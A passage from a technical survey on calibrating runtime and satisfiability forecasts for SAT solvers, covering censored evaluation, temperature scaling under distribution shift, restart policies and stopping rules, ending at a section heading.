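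The user can settle the 12 unknown cases by continuing each run to its own bound, without waiting for it to finish. If those bounds are all 5,000 seconds, this takes at most another 13 hours of computing. Checking the model's 50% bounds instead takes less computing, since more of them will be below the time limit.

A satisfiability forecast can't be scored if the solver is stopped before it finds an answer. If the solver settles 30 of 50 formulas and the classifier is right on 27 of those, the classifier's accuracy on all 50 could be anywhere from 54% to 94%.

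Timeouts also use most of the computing time. If the 30 finished runs average 200 seconds, the 20 stopped runs account for 77% of the total. *Frugal Algorithm Selection* (2024) trains a classifier for each solver to predict which instances will time out. Skipping those instances would save much of this time, but like discarding the stopped runs, it would leave hard instances out of the sample.

Generating instances with known answers avoids timeouts but creates a different bias. Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020), in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, prove that any fast generator of labeled instances for an NP-hard problem draws from an easier problem. The result assumes that some unsatisfiable formulas have no short proofs, which most researchers believe. In their experiment, a network judged whether the results of one database query always include those of another.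 It was right on 94% of test pairs generated the same way as its training data, but was less accurate on pairs drawn directly and labeled by a theorem prover.

D-calibration, a test from *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (2018), checks a whole runtime distribution. For each finished run, the user looks up the forecast probability that the run would last longer than it did. If the forecasts are right, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a tenth of them fall in each of ten equal bins. If a run was stopped before finishing, when its forecast probability was 0.5, its probability at completion would have been below 0.5, so it counts as a fifth of a run in each of the five lowest bins.

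This splitting assumes that the forecast is right about the unobserved part of the run. A run stopped almost immediately adds a tenth to every bin, so a sample of mostly such runs looks calibrated whatever the model predicts. *Countdown Regression* (2018) also warns that the test can be too favorable when stopped runs far outnumber finished ones.

### Temperature scaling and variance rescaling

If the sample shows that a classifier is overconfident, the simplest repair is temperature scaling, with the same number T for every forecast:

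new log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)) / T

With T = 2, a probability of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (3 to 1), and 0.99 becomes 0.91. The user chooses the T that gives the best log score on solved instances outside the training data. In one test by Guo and colleagues, temperature scaling cut an image classifier's ECE from 0.165 to 0.013. They assumed that the test images came from the same distribution as the images used to choose T.

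*Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (2019) proposes a counterpart for numerical forecasts, which multiplies every predicted standard deviation by a factor s and leaves the means alone. For normal errors, *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging* (2021) gives the best factor as

s = √( (1/m) · Σ ((y_i − μ_i) / σ_i)² )

For runtimes, y_i is the true log runtime of solved instance i, μ_i and σ_i are the model's predicted mean and standard deviation, and m is the number of solved instances. If errors are typically twice the predicted standard deviation, s is 2. With 50 runs, the estimate of s is typically off by about 10%. If the estimate is 10% too low, 90% intervals cover 86% of runtimes.

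Temperature scaling can't improve a classifier's ranking of formulas, because it keeps them in the same order. It also leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged, so it can't correct for a new base rate. That correction requires adding a constant to the log-odds.

A single factor also can't correct errors that differ between subfamilies, a limitation that *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) points out for temperature scaling. Suppose a family has two subfamilies of equal size, and the errors are half as large as predicted in the first and twice as large as predicted in the second. The formula gives s = 1.46, and the rescaled 90% intervals cover nearly every run in the first subfamily but only 77% in the second. Separate factors would fix this if the user can tell the subfamilies apart, but each would be estimated from only 25 runs and typically be off by 14%.

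Timeouts can bias the repair as well as the test. Suppose a model predicts 100 seconds for every formula, and its errors in log10 runtime average zero with a standard deviation of 1. With a limit of 1,000 seconds, 84% of runs finish. Because the slowest runs are missing, the finished ones have an average log error of −0.29 and a standard deviation of 0.79. A user who corrected both the mean and the spread from these runs would lower the forecast to 52 seconds, and 15% of runs would exceed the top of the new 90% interval, instead of the intended 5%.

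The censored likelihood avoids this bias if the errors have the assumed shape. *SATzilla* (2011), a paper on a program that chooses among SAT solvers, trains its runtime models with a related method. It replaces each stopped run's time with the expected runtime given that the run lasted past the limit, refits the model, and repeats both steps until the values settle. This can correct the mean, but a standard deviation computed from the filled-in values would be too small, because they lack the spread of real runtimes.

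### Corrections made before the shift

A correction fitted to the original data can fail on new data. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* by making test sets of images, news articles and online ads increasingly different from the training data. Temperature scaling, one such correction, gave good calibration on the original images, but its calibration error rose as the distortion increased. On the ad data, its Brier score after the shift was worse than with no correction.

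Ensembles were the most reliable method overall, though every method became less reliable as the shift grew. An ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks trained from different random starting weights. If three networks give a formula probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.2, the average is 0.68, so disagreement lowers the confidence. Ovadia and colleagues used ten networks but found that five gave most of the benefit.

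Later work mostly confirms the advantage of ensembles. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, such as a change of medical scanner. Ensembles were better calibrated than single models, and calibrating each network before averaging worked better under shift than calibrating the average. Adding a small number of unrelated images to the calibration data helped single models but often made ensembles' calibration worse. Changes that improved calibration under shift often worsened it on the original data.

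Temperature scaling can worsen calibration under shift when a network starts out underconfident, as some newer ones do. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that recent image models were underconfident on familiar images. A shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which partly canceled the underconfidence. On a newly collected set of test images, the ECE of the recent models fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of older models rose by 0.016 to 0.051. Temperature scaling removed the underconfidence on familiar images, so the models no longer had it to offset the effect of a shift. For one recent model, scaling raised the ECE by 0.034 under the strongest distortions.

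*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results for ensembles, from tests of 16 pretrained image networks on satellite and aerial photographs with simulated clouds. At a middle level of cloud, the networks pretrained on satellite or aerial photographs had an average ECE of 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after it. Ensembles helped only partly and made one network's calibration worse under the thickest cloud. A Gaussian-process output layer roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

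These errors may differ in size between images and computations, but in both cases a temperature fitted to old data contains no information about how errors change in a new family. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) notes that nobody can choose the right temperature without labeled data from the new source. For computations, a user can often get those labels by running a solver.

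### Detecting unfamiliar instances

A user can look for signs of a new family before running anything, because the features are cheap to compute. One measure of how unusual an instance is, the Mahalanobis distance, takes the correlations between features into account:

D² = (x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m)

Here x is the instance's list of features, m their training average and Σ their covariance matrix. Suppose the numbers of variables and clauses have a correlation of 0.9. A formula two standard deviations above average on both has a distance of 2.1, but one that is two above on variables and two below on clauses has a distance of 8.9, because formulas with many variables rarely have so few clauses. Another common measure is the average distance to the nearest training instances.

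Some database systems use such checks to decide when to use a learned model. *Delta* (2025) computes the Mahalanobis distance of each query and sends any query beyond a threshold to the database's standard optimizer. A higher threshold sends more queries to the learned model, including more unfamiliar ones. *CARPO* (2025) instead trains a separate classifier to predict whether a query resembles the training data.

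*Unified uncertainty calibration* (Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz, 2023) describes a common threshold that rejects any instance more unusual than 95% of familiar ones. This rejects 5% of familiar instances, even if they are easy for the model, and reduces a gradual measure to a yes or no. The paper instead treats "unfamiliar" as one more possible answer and gives it a probability alongside the others, so an unusual but easy instance can still get a prediction.

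A new family can be easier to recognize from a group of instances than from a single one. One instance that is a standard deviation above the training mean on some feature is unremarkable, but if 50 instances from a new source average that far above it, the difference is about seven standard errors.

Distance measures only how unusual an instance's features are, so an instance can look familiar and still be hard, like the formulas with large backbones that NeuroSAT often misclassified. An unfamiliar instance can also be easy. Roschewitz and colleagues tested a method that adjusts the temperature according to an image's distance from familiar ones. It helped on some datasets, hurt on others and made little difference on many.

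The kind of similarity matters too. *HERO* (2024), which predicts how long database queries will take, found smaller errors on queries whose execution plans shared more parts with the training plans. On another set, which included queries slower than any in the training data, its network systematically underestimated runtimes. Both results concern point errors, not calibration.

### Widening, recalibrating or declining

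A user who suspects a shift has three main options: widening the intervals, recalibrating on solved instances, or declining to predict. The table shows each option applied to an earlier example, in which every formula in a new family takes about 7.6 times as long as predicted and the spread around that is still 0.47 in log10 runtime.

| Response | Solved instances needed | Coverage of 90% intervals | Interval for a forecast of 100 seconds |
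|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | None | 41% | 17 to 590 seconds |
| Double every interval's width on the log scale | None | 92% | 2.8 to 3,500 seconds |
| Rescale the standard deviation | About 50 | 95% | 2.3 to 4,400 seconds |
| Correct the mean | About 50 | About 90% | 130 to 4,500 seconds |
| Decline to predict | None | No intervals | None |

Doubling the width works here only because a factor of two happens to suit the size of the shift. If the formulas took 100 times as long as predicted, the doubled intervals would cover only 17% of the runtimes. Rescaling the standard deviation restores coverage, but most of the resulting interval covers short runtimes that almost never occur. Correcting the mean instead keeps the interval as narrow on the log scale as the original. With 50 finished runs, the estimated correction would typically be off by a factor of only about 1.2. If only the proportions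 of familiar kinds of instance change, weighted conformal prediction can adjust the bounds without new runs.

A user can decline to predict for the whole family or only for the instances where the predictor is least confident. The second option depends on how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures classifiers against a perfect ranking. If a classifier is right on 70% of formulas and answers 80% of them, a perfect ranking gives an accuracy of 0.7/0.8, or 87.5%, on the formulas it answers. An uninformative ranking gives 70%. Temperature scaling hardly changes either figure, because it rarely changes the ranking.

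Ranking answers by confidence can also fail under a shift. In the satellite-image tests, Lehmann and colleagues withheld the 10% of answers with the lowest confidence. This improved accuracy less as the distortions grew, and eventually not at all, because many wrong answers had high confidence. Declining instances that are far from the training data avoids relying on confidence, but it misses hard instances with familiar features.

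The user still needs to test the recalibrated predictor, and testing it on the instances used to choose the correction makes its calibration look slightly better than it is. Holding out 25 of the 50 solved instances for the test avoids this, but raises the standard error of a 90% coverage estimate to 6 percentage points.

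## Setting restart times from predicted runtime distributions

A predicted runtime distribution can help decide when to stop a randomized solver and restart it with a new random seed. Restarting helps when some runs end quickly and others take extremely long, often because of unlucky early choices. But a restart time that suits the training instances can waste a lot of time on a new family of instances, or keep the solver from ever finishing.

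### The expected time with a fixed cutoff

Let q(t) be the chance that a run finishes within t steps. Suppose a program stops every unfinished run after t steps, the cutoff, and starts a new, independent one. Each run succeeds with probability q(t), so the program needs 1/q(t) runs on average. A run takes its next step after step s only if it hasn't finished by then, which has probability 1 − q(s). Adding these probabilities for s from 0 to t − 1 gives the average length of a run, and multiplying by the number of runs gives the expected total time:

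E(t) = (t − Σ q(s)) / q(t)

Suppose a run ends after 1 step with probability 0.1 and otherwise after 1,000 steps. Without restarts, the average is about 900 steps. Restarting after 1 step reduces the average to 10 steps. Restarting after 100 steps gives an average of 901, slightly worse than no restarts, because the 99 extra steps in each unsuccessful run never produce a solution.

Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proved in 1993 that when the runtime distribution is known, no restart policy beats the fixed cutoff that minimizes E(t). Amato, Ashur and Har-Peled (2025) explain in *Faster Sampling-Based Motion Planning via Restarts* that a failed run adds no information about a known distribution, so the program faces the same decision each time. In their tests on planning robot movements, restarts often made the search at least three times faster but gave no advantage on a task with stable runtimes.

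### Which distributions benefit

Lorenz (2017), in *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts*, gives an exact condition. Let Q(p) be the time by which a share p of runs finish, M the mean runtime, and L(p) the share of all running time that the fastest share p of runs take up. Restarts help if and only if, for some p below 1,

(1 − p) · Q(p) / M + L(p) < p

In the example, the fastest tenth of runs take almost none of the total time, so the left side is only 0.001 at p = 0.1. A simpler test is whether the median runtime is less than half the mean. If it is, a cutoff at the median reduces the expected total runtime, because it requires two runs on average and no run can last longer than the median.

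Restarting makes no difference when runtimes follow an exponential distribution, because a run that has already lasted an hour has the same expected remaining time as a new one. When runtimes follow a log-normal distribution, some cutoff always helps in theory, but Lorenz finds that the gain is marginal if the standard deviation of the runtime's natural logarithm is below about 0.8. He advises against restarting when the estimated spread is low, because a poorly chosen cutoff can easily be worse than no cutoff.

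### A sequence for unknown distributions

Luby and colleagues also found a sequence of cutoffs that requires no knowledge of the distribution:

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

The program extends the sequence by repeating everything so far and then adding a run twice as long as the longest one. After the first run of length 4, it has spent four steps on runs of each length (1, 2 and 4). In general, after the first run of length 2^k, it has spent equal time on each of the k + 1 lengths. The length closest to the best cutoff has therefore had 1/(k + 1) of the time, which is why the expected time exceeds the best possible by at most a logarithmic factor.

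That factor can still be 100 or more in some practical cases, including constants, according to *Dynamic Restart Policies* (Kautz, Horvitz and colleagues, 2002). *Choosing restart strategy at partial knowledge of process statistics* (2023) adds that restarting on the sequence can be slower than never restarting, and that no universal strategy exists when time is continuous instead of divided into steps.

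A simpler method multiplies the cutoff by a constant after each failure. *Exploiting Heavy Tails in Training Times of Multilayer Perceptrons* (Cebrián and Cantador, 2007) tested this method on a small neural network that trained slowly from some random starting weights. The method reduced average training time by 9 to 23%, while the best fixed cutoff reduced it by about 40%.

### A cutoff that fails on a new family

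Suppose the program learns the cutoff of 1 from the family in the earlier example and is then used on families in which a run is much less likely to end after one step. All other runs still take 1,000 steps. The table gives the expected total number of steps.

| Policy | Chance 0.1 | Chance 0.0001 | Chance 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restarts | 900 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cutoff of 1 | 10 | 10,000 | Never finishes |
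| Universal sequence | 17 | 10,000 | 11,240 |
| Cutoff of 1, alternating with the universal sequence | At most 20 | At most 20,000 | 22,480 |
| Cutoff of 1, alternating with one uninterrupted run | At most 20 | At most 2,000 | 2,000 |

When two policies alternate and each gets half the steps, the solver takes at most about twice as many steps as it would with the faster policy alone. Alternating with the universal sequence therefore guarantees that the solver finishes if any run length can succeed, but it can take up to twice as many steps on the familiar family. In this example, an uninterrupted run is a better fallback than the universal sequence, but it would be useless in a family where unlucky runs never end.

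With a cutoff of 1, restarting is faster on average than not restarting only if the chance of finishing in one step is above about 0.1%. If the predicted chance is 10% but the true chance is 0.05%, the error is only about ten percentage points, but restarting takes twice as long as not restarting. Even without a shift, DistNet and Bayes DistNet typically had errors of more than ten percentage points somewhere on their predicted curves for factoring problems.

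Less extreme distributions can have the same problem. Suppose runtimes are log-normal with a median of 100 seconds in the training family, and a new family takes ten times as long but has the same relative spread. Lorenz proves that the best cutoff is then also ten times as long. The table shows what happens if the program keeps the old cutoff. Spread is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the runtime.

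| Spread | Cutoff | Old family, with restarts | Old family, without | New family, with restarts | New family, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 s | 147 s | 165 s | 4,300 s | 1,650 s |
| 2 | 5 s | 72 s | 739 s | 1,200 s | 7,400 s |

The program gains 11% on the old family with the smaller spread, but it risks a large loss on new families. With the larger spread, even a cutoff ten times too short is far better than no cutoff.

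### Restart times from predicted curves

Lorenz and Nickerl (2019) predicted a separate restart cutoff for each formula in *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT*. ProbSAT is a solver that starts from a random assignment and changes one variable at a time. They ran it 300 times on each of 1,632 satisfiable random 3-SAT formulas near the satisfiability threshold. They trained a random forest to predict whether a formula's runtimes were closer to a log-normal or a Weibull distribution, and neural networks to predict the distribution's parameters. The predicted distribution determined whether to restart and, if so, at what cutoff.

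Choosing the best cutoff from each formula's own recorded runs would have made the solver 1.39 times as fast on average. This estimate is somewhat optimistic because it uses the same runs to choose and evaluate the cutoff. On 99 new formulas, the predicted cutoffs gave an average speedup of only 1.06 over no restarts. The speedup was 1.22 on the 33 formulas with the longest runtimes among those where the program chose to restart. The solver was also 2.7 times as fast with the predicted cutoffs as with the universal sequence, which shows how much that sequence slows the solver when restarts help little.

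Using the same restart cutoff for every formula was risky, even though the new formulas came from the same generator as the training formulas. An earlier parallel version of ProbSAT restarted after 10 million or 100 million variable flips, which Lorenz and Nickerl found was too early by several orders of magnitude for some formulas.

### Predicting long runs from early behavior

A program can also watch a run and restart it if it seems likely to be long. In *A Bayesian Approach to Tackling Hard Computational Problems*, Horvitz, Ruan and colleagues (2001) tested this idea on completed Latin squares with some cells erased, so every problem had a solution. They used a specialized constraint solver and a general SAT solver. Over each run's first 1,000 choice points, where the solver picks a value that its earlier choices don't force, they recorded measurements such as the depth of the search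 and the number of cells still empty. They then used Bayesian learning to build decision trees that gave the probability of a run being shorter than the median.

In the table, lower log scores are better. The last column gives the score of a model with the same accuracy whose confidence always equals that accuracy.

| Solver | Runs | Accuracy | Log score | With constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
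| Constraint solver | Many runs of one problem | 96.3% | 0.134 | 0.158 |
| Constraint solver | One run each of many problems | 71.5% | 0.562 | 0.598 |
| SAT solver | Many runs of one problem | 60.3% | 0.651 | 0.672 |
| SAT solver | One run each of many problems | 71.5% | 0.557 | 0.598 |

Guessing would be right about half the time. In every row, the trees' probabilities scored better than a constant confidence would have, so they added useful information to the yes-or-no predictions, at least on runs from the same source.

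The 96.3% accuracy is not typical, since the average on ten more problems of the same type was 81%. Each of these models also learned from thousands of runs of the same problem it was tested on. Collecting the runs for one problem took about five days, so such a model doesn't help someone who wants to solve a new problem once.

For the problem with 96.3% accuracy, Horvitz and colleagues calculated an expected time of 27,000 steps if the program restarts runs that the model expects to be long. The best fixed cutoff would take 38,000. Their calculation uses an upper bound on the expected time. If the program observes each run for O steps and stops it by step L, and the model has accuracy A on both long and short runs, the bound is

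[O + (L − O) · (A · q(L) + (1 − A)(1 − q(L)))] / [q(O) + A · (q(L) − q(O))]

Suppose O is 1,000, L is 18,000, half of all runs finish by L, and almost none finish by O. The bound is 19,000/A, or about 19,800 steps at 96% accuracy and 31,700 at 60%. Without a model, stopping every run at L gives a bound of 36,000, so the model is worth using only if its accuracy is above 53%. If its accuracy dropped to 30% on a new family, the bound would rise to 63,000.

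### Dynamic cutoffs

Kautz and colleagues developed this into a full policy, in which the cutoff depends on the early behavior of the run. They studied the case where each run is on a new problem and the goal is to solve any one of them. They set the cutoffs using the actual runtimes of the training runs that reached each leaf, rather than the tree's own probabilities. This corrects the tree's errors as long as new runs resemble the training runs.

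A run is worth continuing only if the expected extra time, divided by the extra chance of success, is less than the expected time of the whole policy. Suppose the policy's expected time is 3,300 steps and continuing a run would take about 100 more. If continuing adds a 5% chance of success, the ratio is 2,000 and the program should continue, but at 2% the ratio is 5,000 and it should restart. If the model predicts 5% when the true chance is 2%, the program will repeatedly continue runs it should restart.

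The table shows the expected number of choice points on test problems from the same generators. The "separate cutoffs" policy predicts whether a run will be short or long, then uses the cutoff that is best for that kind of run alone.

| Policy | Latin squares, constraint solver | Latin squares, SAT solver | Graph coloring | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic, one cutoff per leaf | 3,295 | 8,962 | 9,499 | 5,099 |
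| Best fixed cutoff | 6,534 | 12,551 | 13,894 | 6,402 |
| Separate cutoffs | 17,617 | 12,055 | 14,669 | 6,962 |
| Universal sequence | 12,804 | 29,320 | 38,623 | 17,359 |

The dynamic policy took 20 to 50% less time than the best fixed cutoff. (The paper's text gives 40 to 65%, which doesn't match its results.) Separate cutoffs did worse than ignoring the predictions in three of the four cases. The best cutoff for long runs is chosen as if the next run will be long too, but a restart might produce a short one.

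The best observation window was 10 choice points. Predictions were clearly more accurate after 100, but observing every run for longer added more time than the better predictions saved.

### Repeated runs on the same formula

The fixed cutoff is optimal only if the runtime distribution is known. Kautz and colleagues give an example in which a run takes either 10 or 100 steps, with equal probability. If each run is an independent draw, the best policy is to restart after 10 steps, which takes 20 steps on average. But if the program must solve a single formula that takes either 10 steps on every run or 100 on every run, a cutoff of 10 would never solve the formula if it takes 100, so the best fixed policy is not to restart.

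When all runs are on one formula, each failure is evidence that the formula is hard. Suppose a formula is equally likely to come from the family where a run has a 0.1 chance of ending after one step or from the one where every run takes 1,000 steps. A program that starts with a cutoff of one step should switch to an uninterrupted run after 43 failures, when the chance that the formula is from the easier family is about 1%. It then takes 531 steps on average, compared with 950 without restarts and 505 if the family were known from the start.

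This protection doesn't require an accurate estimate of how common the hard family is. If the program had given the hard family a probability of only 1 in 1,000, it would still switch after 109 failures and solve a hard formula in 1,109 steps. It would never switch if that probability were zero.

Ruan, Horvitz and Kautz (2002) showed how to compute the best policy for such cases with dynamic programming, which finds the best cutoff for every possible belief state. They applied it to more realistic data in *Hardness-Aware Restart Policies* (2003), with 800 training problems and 200 test problems from each of four sources. Their program grouped the training problems by median runtime, then updated the probability that a new problem belonged to each group after each failed run. The table gives the expected number of choice points on the test problems.

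| Policy | Latin squares, constraint solver | Latin squares, SAT solver | Graph coloring | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed cutoff on the training problems | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |
| Universal sequence | 191,060 | 120,363 | 64,793 | 23,723 |
| Updated beliefs, two groups | 78,959 | 52,636 | 18,475 | 8,772 |
| Best cutoff for each test problem | 33,869 | 30,084 | 15,083 | 4,005 |

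The fixed cutoff failed because it was too short for some of the harder test problems. The test problems came from the same sources as the training problems, so a cutoff can fail this way even when the problem family stays the same.

These results assume that each run starts from scratch. Many modern SAT solvers keep learned clauses when they restart, so q(t) changes from run to run. *A Reinforcement Learning based Reset Policy for CDCL SAT Solvers* (2024) applies machine learning to such solvers.

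### Restarting language models and agents

None of these solver studies tested a learned restart policy on a family of instances missing from its training data. *Restart Schedules for Ensembles of Problem Instances* offers algorithms that adapt the schedule as new instances arrive, which might help after a shift. The closest test of transfer is in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026), which studied 194 attempts by AI agents to fix 19 bugs in SymPy, a Python library for mathematics. When calls to the model were limited, restarting unfinished attempts partway through raised one model's success rate by 2.29 percentage points but lowered a second model's by 42.29. The gain came from a single failed attempt and did not recur on new sets of tasks.

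Accurate failure predictions don't guarantee useful restarts. Suppose half of all attempts would succeed, and a monitor correctly classifies 90% of both successes and failures. If it restarts every attempt it predicts will fail, it restarts half of them, including a tenth of those that would have succeeded. The overall success rate falls from 50% to 45% if fresh attempts never succeed in the remaining budget, and rises to 85% if they succeed 80% of the time.

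The length of a language model's reasoning can have the kind of long tail that favors restarts. *When Does Optical Context Compression Pay Off?* (2026) measured responses by models that read text as images. For one DeepSeek model, responses that had reached 256 tokens continued for about 1,200 more on average, while those that had reached 8,000 continued for about 3,500 more. A new response averages at most about 1,500 tokens, so restarting the long ones would probably save tokens if length didn't depend on the question. But these averages combine many questions, and very long responses tended to recur on the same ones. After a response in the longest 10%, the next response to the same question was also in that group 43 to 58% of the time.

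A restart also discards useful work. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) compared continuing a model's partial reasoning with starting again on the same total budget. Continuing did better in all nine comparisons, by a median of 31 percentage points.

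## Deciding whether to compute at all

Someone with a formula and a forecast can start a solver or act on the predicted answer without running one. Once a solver is running, they can continue, switch to another solver, or stop and act on the prediction. The best choice depends on the forecast, the value of the answer, and the resources needed to compute it.

### A stopping rule

Suppose the answer is worth V, each second of computing costs c, and h(t) is the chance that a run still going after t seconds finishes in the next one. The next second pays for itself if

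h(t) · V > c

If the chance h(t) only falls with time, a program should run until h(t) drops below c/V, because every later second is less worthwhile. With V = 1,000 and c = 1, that threshold is 0.001.

If h(t) can rise, the rule may stop too early. A solver that always takes 500 seconds has no chance of finishing in the first second, so the rule would never start it, even though the run costs 500 and earns 1,000. The program should instead continue if, for some later time, the chance of finishing by then multiplied by V exceeds the expected cost of running until then.

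Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) prove general versions of both points in *Selecting Computations*. Whenever the one-step rule continues, the best policy does too. If the one-step rule would stop now and in every situation that could follow, the best policy also stops now. They also prove a limit on the best policy's average number of steps, which here works out to at most 1,000 seconds. These results assume that the model's probabilities are right.

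### Why the tail matters

If a solver's runtime is exponential, its chance of finishing in the next second stays the same however long it has run, so under the rule a program either runs the solver until it finishes or never starts it. In the example, a program should run a solver with a mean of 500 seconds until it finishes, for an average profit of 500, and should never start one with a mean of 2,000. If a model predicts a mean of 900 when the true mean is 2,000, the program runs the solver to the end on every formula and loses an average of 1,000 on each.

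A long-tailed runtime distribution can be used to set a stopping time. Suppose the chance that a run lasts longer than t seconds is (1 + t/100)^(−a), where a smaller a means a heavier tail. Then h(t), the chance that a run still going at t seconds finishes in the next second, is about a/(100 + t). A rule that stops the run when h(t) falls to 0.001 therefore stops it at t = 1,000a − 100.

| a | Stop after | Runs finished by then | Average profit |
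|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 400 s | 55% | 306 |
| 1 | 900 s | 90% | 670 |
| 2 | 1,900 s | 99.8% | 903 |

The tail of the forecast also has the least data behind it. Suppose a model learned the middle row's curve from runs with a limit of 300 seconds, by which time 75% had finished. The stopping time of 900 seconds then depends on an assumption about the other 25%. If a new family has the same curve up to 300 seconds but its remaining runs never finish, the program wastes 600 seconds on each of them, and its average profit is 461 instead of the 611 it would get by stopping at 300.

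A model can also cause a run to be stopped too soon. In the earlier example of exponential runtimes with a mean of 1,000 seconds, the survival forest trained with a 500-second limit assigns zero probability to a run finishing after 500 seconds. If the answer is worth 2,000 seconds of computing, stopping at that limit yields an average net gain of 393 seconds, while letting every run finish yields 1,000.

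Time spent on a formula without solving it is evidence that the formula is hard, as are failed runs when a program restarts on the same formula. Suppose runtimes are exponential, with a mean of 100 seconds for the easy half of the formulas and 10,000 seconds for the hard half. With V = 1,000, the program should stop after 233 seconds. If 90% of the formulas were hard, it should stop after 11 seconds. If the program keeps the 233-second limit on a family with only hard formulas, its average net loss is about 207 per formula, in the same units as V.

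Horvitz and colleagues (2001) trained separate models for runs that had already passed 5,000, 8,000 and 11,000 steps. On one problem, these models classified runs as long or short with 78%, 80% and 85% accuracy, compared with 79% for a single model. Their simplest rule for switching abandons a run when its expected remaining time exceeds the expected time of a new run, on the same problem or another. They also cite work by Horvitz and Klein that updated the probability that a statement was true while a theorem prover was still running.

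### What the answer adds to the prediction

If a model already predicts the answer, the value of running the solver, V, is the expected loss from the mistakes it would prevent. Suppose a wrong decision about a formula costs 10,000. Acting on a calibrated prediction with 90% confidence then loses 1,000 on average, so V is 1,000. At 99% confidence V is 100, and at 70% it is 3,000.

If the middle row's runtimes don't depend on the answer, the program should not run at all at 99% confidence, but should run for up to 900 seconds at 90% and up to 2,900 seconds at 70%. If a classifier's confidence is 99% on a new family but its accuracy is only 70%, the program skips runs that would have been worth about 2,560 each. Miscalibration in the predicted answer can therefore do as much harm as miscalibration in the predicted runtime.

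Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, define the expected value of computation as the expected improvement in the decision minus the loss caused by the extra computing. In their example, a patient in intensive care has trouble breathing, and a program must recommend for or against a ventilator. It can act on a rough probability of respiratory failure or keep calculating while the patient waits.

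Further calculation helps only if it could change the recommendation. Suppose a ventilator is the right choice above a probability of 30%, and the current estimate is 60%. The full calculation isn't worth doing if it would give either 50% or 70%, but it might be if it would give 20% a third of the time and 80% otherwise. The program therefore needs to forecast how its estimate could change, and if that forecast is too narrow, it will act too soon.

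In Russell and Wefald's version, described in *Learning to select computations* (2017), a computation's value is the improvement it could lead to, directly or through later computations, minus a penalty for all the computing involved. The program acts when no computation has a positive value. Finding the best sequence of computations can be harder than the original problem (*Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, 2018), so practical programs approximate it.

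For solvers whose solutions vary in quality, *Optimally Stopped Optimization* (2016) derives the rule of stopping at the first solution whose cost is no higher than the lowest achievable average total of solution and computing costs. If each run costs 1 and gives a solution with a cost spread evenly between 0 and 100, this threshold is about 14. But if solutions in a new family always cost at least 20, a program that still uses the threshold of 14 never stops.

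### Preferences over runtimes

Average runtime can be a poor measure of what people want from a solver. Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden (2022), in *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions*, compare two algorithms on 100 problems. The first solves 99 of them in a second each and runs for ten days on the last without solving it. The second runs for ten days on every problem and solves none. Most people would prefer the first, but its average runtime could be higher if its last run would take a century to finish.

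Graham and colleagues start from six axioms, including that people prefer faster answers and would rather solve a problem than fail. They prove that anyone who accepts these axioms ranks algorithms by expected utility, where a run's utility falls as its runtime grows. One such utility is V − ct for a run that finishes and −ct for one that doesn't, as in the stopping rule. Minimizing average runtime under a time limit corresponds to V = 0, which would mean the answer is worthless. Run2Survive's risk-averse choice of solver also fits this framework.

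An uncertain deadline limits how much the tail of the runtime distribution matters. If someone knows only that the deadline is an hour away on average, Graham and colleagues recommend a utility of e^(−t/3600), with t in seconds, so an answer after ten minutes is worth 0.85 and one after three hours is worth 0.05. By their bound, about 670 runs, each capped at three hours, are enough to estimate an algorithm's expected utility to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, even if its average runtime is infinite. The runs have to use instances from the family in question, and they could take up to 2,000 hours in total.

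The choice of utility function can matter a lot. Graham and colleagues picked the best of 972 settings for the solver Minisat under one utility function and scored it under another. In the worst case, the chosen setting achieved 63% of the utility of the best setting under the second function.

### Fixed solvers and backups

Some safeguards don't need calibrated forecasts. Before choosing a solver, *SATzilla* runs one or two preset solvers for a few seconds. In the 2007 version, March_dl04 ran for five seconds and solved 48% of the formulas in each of two sets, random and handmade. A second solver then ran for two seconds and solved 29% of the remaining random formulas and 5% of the remaining handmade ones. About 63% of the random formulas and half the handmade ones therefore needed no prediction. These figures exclude formulas that none of the seven candidate solvers could finish in 20 minutes,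 so the preset solvers could solve a much smaller share of a harder family.

If SATzilla can't compute a formula's features, it runs a backup solver. For a mixture of all formula types, the designers chose as the backup the solver that did best on formulas whose feature computation had timed out, although a different solver was best overall. If SATzilla selects a solver using the features and that solver crashes, it runs the one with the next-best forecast. *SATzilla2012* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues) added a model that predicts whether computing the features will take more than 90 seconds. If so, the program goes straight to the backup.

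These backups respond only to missing features and crashes, so they don't start when a bad forecast leads SATzilla to choose a solver that runs for an hour without finishing. Running a second solver alongside the first would limit the time lost but, as with the alternating restart policies, would use up to twice the computation.

### A guarantee that holds for any prediction

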